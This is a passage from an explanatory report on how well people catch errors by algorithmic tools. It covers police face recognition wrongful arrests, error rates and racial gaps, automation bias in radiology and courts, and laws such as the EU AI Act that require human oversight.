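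According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the sworn statement for Dillon's warrant omitted that the image was of low quality, that a search of licence-plate cameras suggested his vehicles had not been in the county around the day of the incident, and that the culprit was supposed to be a regular at the restaurant, which was implausible for somebody who lived in Fort Myers. It also omitted that Dillon had firmly denied the accusation and had distinctive features that the suspect lacked. If this account is right, the investigator looked for other evidence and found some but kept it from the judge, which is a worse failure than in Osorio's case and closer to ordinary misconduct than to automation bias.

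Courts have not settled what should happen when police hide a face recognition search. In Ohio, a trial judge excluded evidence in a case where a detective told the court about an "identification" without saying that it came from face recognition. In its amicus brief in *State v. Tolbert*, the ACLU of Ohio argues that the other facts could not justify the warrant without the identification. An appeals court reversed the judge's order in September 2025.

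### How many cases there are

The ACLU counts Dillon as at least the fifteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested after a face recognition error, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (June 2026). The Washington Post had counted eight in January 2025. Some cases become public only years after the arrest, usually when somebody sues, so the higher count does not show that such arrests became twice as common.

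Fifteen is a minimum, because suspects learn that software picked them out only if police tell them or a lawyer finds out, and prosecutors may drop a weak case before either happens. The harm in a single case can also be large. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

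For *Arrested by AI*, the Post's reporters also reviewed documents from 23 police departments with detailed records of their face searches. Officers in 15 of those departments had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against department policy. The reporters concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi, would probably have cleared most of the eight people wrongly arrested.

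This is the best evidence that officers often break the lead-only rule, but it does not show how often. A department counts among the 15 whether it made one such arrest or hundreds, and departments that keep detailed records may be more careful than the rest. Many of the people arrested without other evidence were presumably guilty. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) goes further in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, arguing that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate.

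### What inspectors found in Britain and New York

In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published an inspection of retrospective facial recognition (RFR), which means searching a database for a face after a crime. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes The Guardian's report on the inspection. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

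The inspectors also found that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces in them, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The people in those photographs could still turn up as candidates.

The inspectors' "small number" is hard to interpret without a total. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, connects the inspection with 291,341 UK police searches. If one in 1,000 of those searches led to inappropriate action, there would be about 290 cases. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know the rule. Training could fix that much more easily than it could stop investigators who know the rule from giving in to a persuasive match.

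Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also audited police forces. According to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026), the ICO found in August 2026 that forces complied better when they used live cameras than when they searched databases after the event. This may be partly because live cameras attract far more public attention.

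New York City's Department of Investigation examined the police department's face recognition searches and made 17 recommendations. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which draws on reporting by the local news site Patch, says the department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. Skipping the review removes one of the few chances to catch an error before an investigator sees a name, though it doesn't mean the result was wrong.

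Some New York investigators had also broken policy by searching with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects. The practice dates back to at least 2017. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), by Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law, describes a case from that year in which New York detectives got no useful results from a blurred image of a beer thief. One of them thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a picture of Harrelson and arrested a man from the resulting list. Such a search finds people who look like the celebrity, and its only link to the suspect is an officer's impression that the two look alike.

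### Unequal errors and the choice of threshold

An earlier test prompted Britain's inspection by finding racial bias in the software that searches the Police National Database. The government's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured how often a search returned at least one face scoring above the match threshold when the right person was not in the database. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) also gives 9.9% as the highest rate.

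A false positive here is a wrong face on a list, and a reviewer may still reject that face. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says police leaders were confident that training and established practice protected the public from the bias. The inspectorate has since found that some investigators lacked that training or ignored it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator, the ICO, complained that nobody had told it about the problem until shortly before the results came out.

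The size of the gap depends on the threshold. Suppose similarity scores for images of two different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average is 0.2 in group A and 0.3 in group B, perhaps because the software was trained on fewer faces like those in group B. Scores for two images of the same person average 0.8 in both groups, with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | Wrong matches per 100,000 comparisons, group A | Wrong matches per 100,000 comparisons, group B | True matches missed |
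|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 135 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 | 16% |

The stricter threshold removes nearly all the wrong matches in group B, but police also miss 14 more true matches in every 100. Far fewer people are at risk, yet the ratio between the groups grows from about 43 to about 110. Reporting only the ratio can therefore make a safer setting look worse.

In December 2025, The Guardian reported that British police leaders had raised the match threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision the following month when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were surely wrong and some right, but without records of how each one turned out, the forces could not know how many of each they had lost.

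Other face recognition software has shown gaps like those in the British software. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms and found that false positives in one-to-one matching were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. Rates were especially high for African and East Asian faces. Several algorithms from China did not have high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training images matter. The NPL's results show that a police system could still have large gaps several years later.

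Errors also fall unevenly because police search for some groups more often than others, so even software with equal error rates would make more mistakes per person about those groups. In South Wales, officers can photograph somebody with a phone and search for the face on the spot. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Officers scanned 271 people in 2025, and 24% of them were from ethnic minorities, who made up about 7% of the population and 11% of those arrested. Ethnic minority people were about four times as likely to be scanned as white people relative to population, and about two and a half times as likely relative to arrests.

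### How officers respond to live alerts

POST reports that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition as of March 2026. After an alert, the officer on the street needs reasonable grounds to make an arrest, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*.

The closest study of these decisions is the 2019 *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, for which Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six trial deployments. Of the 42 alerts they analysed, staff rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the people in the accepted alerts disappeared into the crowd. Officers checked the identities of the other 22 and found that 14 were the wrong person.

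Even if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, human review raised the share of correct alerts only from 8 in 38 (21%) to 8 in 22 (36%), leaving out the four people who got away. Fussey and Murray also described a "presumption to intervene", meaning officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop somebody.

Later results are much better, mainly because the software makes far fewer mistakes. The 2024–25 London figures below come from the Metropolitan Police's own annual report. The Western Australian figures come from CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), which relays what police there announced.

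| | London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Western Australia, June to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3.1 million | 1.38 million |
| Known wrong alerts | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts per million faces | 3 | 7 |
| Arrests | 962 | 122 |

Police in Western Australia gave an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes this method. Almost no one who walks past a camera is on the watchlist, so counting everyone makes any system look almost perfect. The share of alerts that are wrong is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust one. In London it was 10 out of 2,077, or about 0.5%. In Western Australia, if all 122 arrests followed correct alerts, it was at most 9 out of 131, or 7%.

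These counts probably include only the errors that police discovered. If officers did not stop somebody after an alert, they may never have learned whether the alert was correct. The figures also do not measure how many wanted people walked past undetected.

A strict threshold helps to explain the low error rates. A government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, records a three-day operation at the port of Holyhead with a threshold of 0.64. The system compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942, or about 4 million comparisons. A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would have produced about 40 false alerts. The operation produced no alerts, false or correct.

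Racial differences can remain even when errors are rare. In a 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's software, the NPL found no significant differences at thresholds of 0.6 or above, but more false positives for Black people at lower thresholds. In the force's later annual figures, 8 of the 10 wrong alerts involved Black people. If half of those at risk of a wrong alert had been Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 5% of the time. The software is one possible cause. Others are where police place the cameras and who is on the watchlist, since Black passers-by are more likely to resemble someone on a list that includes many Black people.

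Better software may also weaken the officer's check. In London, an officer would now see about 200 correct alerts for every wrong one. The students in Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment missed many more errors after a long run of correct labels.

### The case for police use

Police often have only an image of a suspect, and a face search can give them a name to investigate. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches the year before. The specialist unit returned possible matches in 1,851 cases, and 998 arrests followed. The unit returned no candidate in about three-quarters of cases, so its staff did not simply pass on the first face from each search.

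More recent claims are similar. Gikay (2026), a legal academic at Brunel University, argued in evidence to the British government that live cameras and database searches have proved effective at catching suspects and people wanted by the courts. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government credits the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year and promises new safeguards.

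Arrest totals overstate the benefit of face recognition if police would have found some of these people anyway, and not every arrest leads to a conviction. No force appears to have run a trial that could distinguish the cases that needed face recognition from those that ordinary police work would have solved. The benefit is fairly easy to believe for people wanted on a warrant, because police already have a reason to arrest them, only need to find them, and can confirm their identity within minutes.

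This also explains why live cameras have probably led to fewer wrongful arrests than database searches. A passer-by who is wrongly flagged can show identification to prove that they are not the person on the watchlist. In Western Australia, officers spoke to all nine people who were wrongly flagged and arrested none of them. Identification could not clear Williams or Osorio, because police believed that each of them was the unknown person in an image. They needed to prove where they had been months earlier.

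Some forces have also acted on problems before an outsider made them. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Critics also keep their own records. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, offers an alternative to the Metropolitan Police's account of its cameras.

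### The missing error rate

No police force is known to publish how often its reviewers wrongly accept a stranger or wrongly reject the right person. The tests on Australian passport staff measured both errors because the researchers knew the correct answers. To measure them, a police force would have to save each candidate list, record whom the reviewer chose and why, and later add what the investigation found. Big Brother Watch says British forces do not even log all their searches.

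The known wrongful arrests cannot fill this gap. If New York's reviewers passed on a name in a quarter of the 26,000 searches in 2025, they passed on 6,500 names. An error rate of 1% would mean that innocent people came under suspicion 65 times, and a rate of 10% would mean 650 times. Either figure could fit with very few known wrongful arrests, because a competent investigator drops most wrong leads before making an arrest.

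Wrong rejections usually leave no trace at all. Even Detroit's audit cannot find them, because it covers only searches that led to a warrant.

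## Ways to improve human review, and the laws that require it

Every time police arrested an innocent person after a face search, somebody could have rejected the match first. Courts, hospitals and police forces can try to make human review more reliable by changing what reviewers see, when they see it and what happens to them if they disagree with the software. Lawmakers have mostly required only that a person be involved.

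### The risk of disagreeing on the record

A reviewer may be less willing to contradict software if a record of the disagreement could later count against them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and judged which patients needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

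The radiologists first worked alone. In the other three sessions they saw and heard a result, "normal" or "abnormal", that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made up the results, and 12 were wrong. In one session the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay on file, and in another that the results would not be kept. In the last session the results stayed on file and a box marked whatever the AI had called abnormal. One radiologist guessed that the experiment was about the readers' behaviour, so the figures cover the other five.

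| | Cancers missed, of the 4 that the AI called normal | Needless CT scans, of the 8 healthy patients that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The harm from wrong results is clear, and in 2026 Taib and colleagues found a similar loss with real mammography software. The evidence for either remedy is much weaker. Five radiologists reading four cancers make only 20 readings per session, so the improvement from 33% to 21% amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes also always came last. The AI had called the missed cancers normal, so they never had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the rest.

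Deleting the AI's results would also destroy the records that a hospital needs to measure how often the software and its radiologists are wrong.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrides AI

Radiologists have some reason to worry about the record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The versions differed only in what they said about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

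| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors viewed the radiologist less favorably for overriding a correct alarm from the software, and agreeing with the software when it wrongly found nothing did not clearly protect the radiologist. Radiologists who wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore follow up nearly every alarm, as two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to do. Telling jurors how often the software is wrong helped the radiologist, so a hospital that measures its software's error rate may be able to use that rate in court.

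Doctors may judge colleagues in a similar way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults and 248 German physicians about a doctor whose patient came to harm after a standard or an unusual dose of a cancer drug. The Americans rated the decision to give the unusual dose 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness when the doctor followed the AI's advice and 4.74 when the doctor went against it. The German physicians showed the same pattern, which matters because German courts rely on medical experts instead of juries.

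These results come from people judging short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. But the results fit Albright's argument that an official bail recommendation takes some of the blame off a judge who follows it.

### Showing when the software is unsure

Software could show radiologists which of its predictions to rely on. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a system presented at a radiology conference in December. The system sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group, and suggests that radiologists use their own judgment for the uncertain ones. Average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

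The idea fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists did worse after seeing predictions in the middle of the range. But cancer must have been extremely common in the test, because about a third of the exams that readers cleared without AI turned out to show it. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says the system needs larger studies and tests in more varied screening populations.

Uncertainty scores cannot flag errors that the software makes confidently. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified images of blood cells with an uncertainty score next to each prediction. They agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. The predictions included confident errors, and the study did not test experts without the scores, so the scores may still have helped somewhat.

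*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, only two of which examined the effect of displaying the software's certainty. In one, clinicians did better overall when they saw how certain the software was, but worse when it was highly certain.

### Explanations

AI explanations, such as coloured areas on a scan, are meant to help readers reject bad advice, but they often fail. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and reduced it in two. In three studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

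One of the reviewed experiments helps to explain why. In 2024, it had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated advice. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, and those who saw examples were correct 85.3% of the time. When it was wrong, both groups were correct only about a quarter of the time. Physicians accepted advice with boxes faster whether or not it was right. A box saves time by showing where the software found something, but a reader can still misjudge what is there.

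Even an explanation that exposes an AI model's mistake may not be enough to stop people from following it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had breathing failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, and their explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference was not significant.

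More recent results are similar. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians. In it, 88% said it was important for AI to explain its diagnoses, yet half trusted false ones. Asking doctors whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it protects patients.

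A plain warning may work better, at least in simple tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, published in April 2026, reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with a biased AI and concludes that warnings reduced the AI's influence. But in the earlier experiment with COMPAS scores, a warning about racial bias made no significant difference.

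### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers can't simply copy the software's answer if they commit to their own before seeing it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers with each X-ray. The other gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

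Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their own answers. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first took no more time overall. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answers immediately did only slightly better, because they also followed its mistakes.

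If judging first mainly reduces the tool's influence, the benefit of judging first depends on how good the tool is. The invented person from earlier is right 80% of the time alone and sides with the tool in 70% of disagreements. Suppose judging first cuts the 70% to 40%, and the person's errors are independent of the tool's.

| | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
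| Sees advice immediately | 87% | 73% |
| Judges first | 84% | 76% |

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects reviewers from a weak tool but reduces the benefit of a strong one. This may be why the evidence is mixed. Green and Chen's participants made slightly better bail predictions when they judged first, but the only study of this question in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians did better when they saw the AI's answer first.

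Judging a case before seeing the AI's result may protect the reviewer in court, whether or not it improves accuracy. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it without AI and then again with the result. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions.

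Radiologists can read images on a large scale before they see the software's marks. In the MASAI trial, they read each mammogram first without the marks and then with them, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). The trial did not compare this with the opposite order, and the software had already sorted the exams by risk.

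### Averaging two independent opinions

A person and a tool can also contribute to a decision without the person seeing the tool's answer. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 57 examiners and other groups, including students. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Examiners had up to three months to finish and reached a median AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for students. The best of four algorithms reached 0.96.

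The researchers then converted the algorithm's similarity scores to the examiners' rating scale and averaged them with each examiner's ratings. The median AUC of these combinations was 1.0, meaning that at least half of them ranked every same-person pair of faces above every different-person pair.

In the advice experiments, people had to decide when to trust the software, and they were bad at it. Averaging removes that decision. If an examiner's rating is slightly towards "same" (+1) and the software's is strongly towards "different" (−3), the average is −1, which favours "different". The more extreme rating determines which way the result leans, so a confident examiner can still outweigh a weak software score. Averaging also partly cancels out random errors if the two ratings are independent, which they would not be if the examiner had already seen the software's score.

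The measure d′ from the face-matching experiments shows how much this can help. If both sets of ratings have the same amount of random error and the errors are independent, the average has

d′ = (d′ of the examiner + d′ of the software) / √2.

AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96 correspond to d′ values of about 2.1 and 2.5. The average then has a d′ of 3.3, or an AUC of 0.99, close to what Phillips and colleagues found.

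Today's software changes the calculation. Carragher and colleagues report that many leading algorithms are more than 99.9% accurate on clear photographs. An accuracy of 99.9% corresponds to a d′ of about 6.2. Averaging this with the same examiner gives

(6.2 + 2.1) / √2 = 5.9,

which is worse than the software alone. Giving the software's score more weight avoids the loss, but even the best weights raise d′ only to 6.5. Examiners also do better on clear photographs than on the hard pairs in the 2018 test, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Averaging probably has most to offer on poor security-camera images, where software makes more mistakes. It will help less if people and software make the same mistakes, as they often do with faces.

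Averaging also cannot produce the reasons a court may want from an examiner. An examiner could still write an independent report before the software's score is added.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI in "high-risk" uses, which include face searches, some police and court tools, and many medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

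As an extra safeguard for face searches, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This does not apply to one-to-one matching that only confirms a claimed identity, as at a passport gate. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check is considered disproportionate under that law. Those are the main uses of face searches, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect. Under a separate provision without this exception, police may not rely solely on a match from a search of recorded images to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

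The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each accepts 20% of wrong matches and their errors are independent, both will accept 4%. But if both are fooled by the same 20%, such as close lookalikes, the second reviewer catches none of them. The word "separately" is important because a reviewer who sees the other's decision may be swayed by it. Howard and colleagues found that a label from another person influenced people about as much as one from a computer. A second check also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer confirms 90% of correct matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 81%.

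None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for face searches and other listed uses, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the 2026 amendments moved the start to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for regulated products.

### State laws in the United States

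American rules on risk scores vary by state. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI tools from making decisions about pretrial release, sentencing or parole without a human decision-maker. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. Since 2019, Idaho has required the data and records behind pretrial tools to be public. California passed a law that year requiring regular checks of how well its tools predict.

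New Jersey, which uses the PSA, requires judges to explain in writing why they depart from a risk assessment's recommendation on release conditions. The explanations could show whether judges have relevant information that the tool doesn't use. But following a recommendation takes less writing than departing from it, so the rule may also discourage good overrides. Requiring a short reason for every decision would avoid this but give judges more work.

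Some states have written into law the rule that a face recognition match is only a lead. Washington's 2020 law forbids police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. For other important decisions based on face recognition, it requires "meaningful human review", which it defines as review by someone who is trained and has the power to change the decision. Maryland's 2024 law also requires independent evidence, and it makes prosecutors tell defendants about the search. Telling defendants could expose the kind of omission that Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges in the Kentucky case.

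### Ben Green's objection

None of the laws above requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. Ben Green, who ran the bail prediction experiment with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibited decisions made solely by software, some required that people be free to override it, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell good advice from bad, which they mostly cannot. In experiments, people struggle to do so even when they have the power to override the software.

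Green thinks such policies can do harm as well. An agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that built it. Green would require an agency to show, before using a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

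Later research, including Angelova and colleagues' study of judges and the experiment with British mammogram readers, mostly supports the claim about ability. But some people use their discretion well, including about a tenth of those judges. MASAI also shows that a screening programme can test a combination of people and software before adopting it, which is close to what Green asks for.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, found less reason for concern about automation itself. In three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. This only partly answers Green, because people could be too willing to follow both. In one of the experiments with members of the public, participants followed advice more readily when it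 matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm had made them more careful.

### Due process and accountability

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity and taking responsibility. They largely agree with Green that adding a person does not reliably fix a system's mistakes, and they argue that lawmakers should say what they want the person to do.

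Due process is the legal principle that the state must treat people fairly before taking away their freedom or property. A defendant who faces jail should usually be able to hear the case against them and answer it. A judge can listen to a fact that isn't among the nine the PSA uses, such as a job that starts on Monday, and explain why it does or doesn't matter. This argument for human review can hold even if the judge predicts crime less well than the score, but it is much weaker where judges decide from a file and the defendant has no chance to speak.

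The accountability argument for human review is that somebody must answer for a wrong decision. Osorio can sue the detective who had him arrested, and the court can ask what the detective did to check the match. Green's worry about misplaced blame is strongest when reviewers cannot realistically find the error, for instance when they have seconds to compare two near-identical faces. It applies less to the failure described in Osorio's lawsuit, because a call to his employer could have cleared him.

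Laws can require that kind of check directly. Maryland's rule on independent evidence requires police to find information that the software does not have, which is ordinary detective work. Article 14 calls for reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, wrong labels influenced even students who tried to ignore them.
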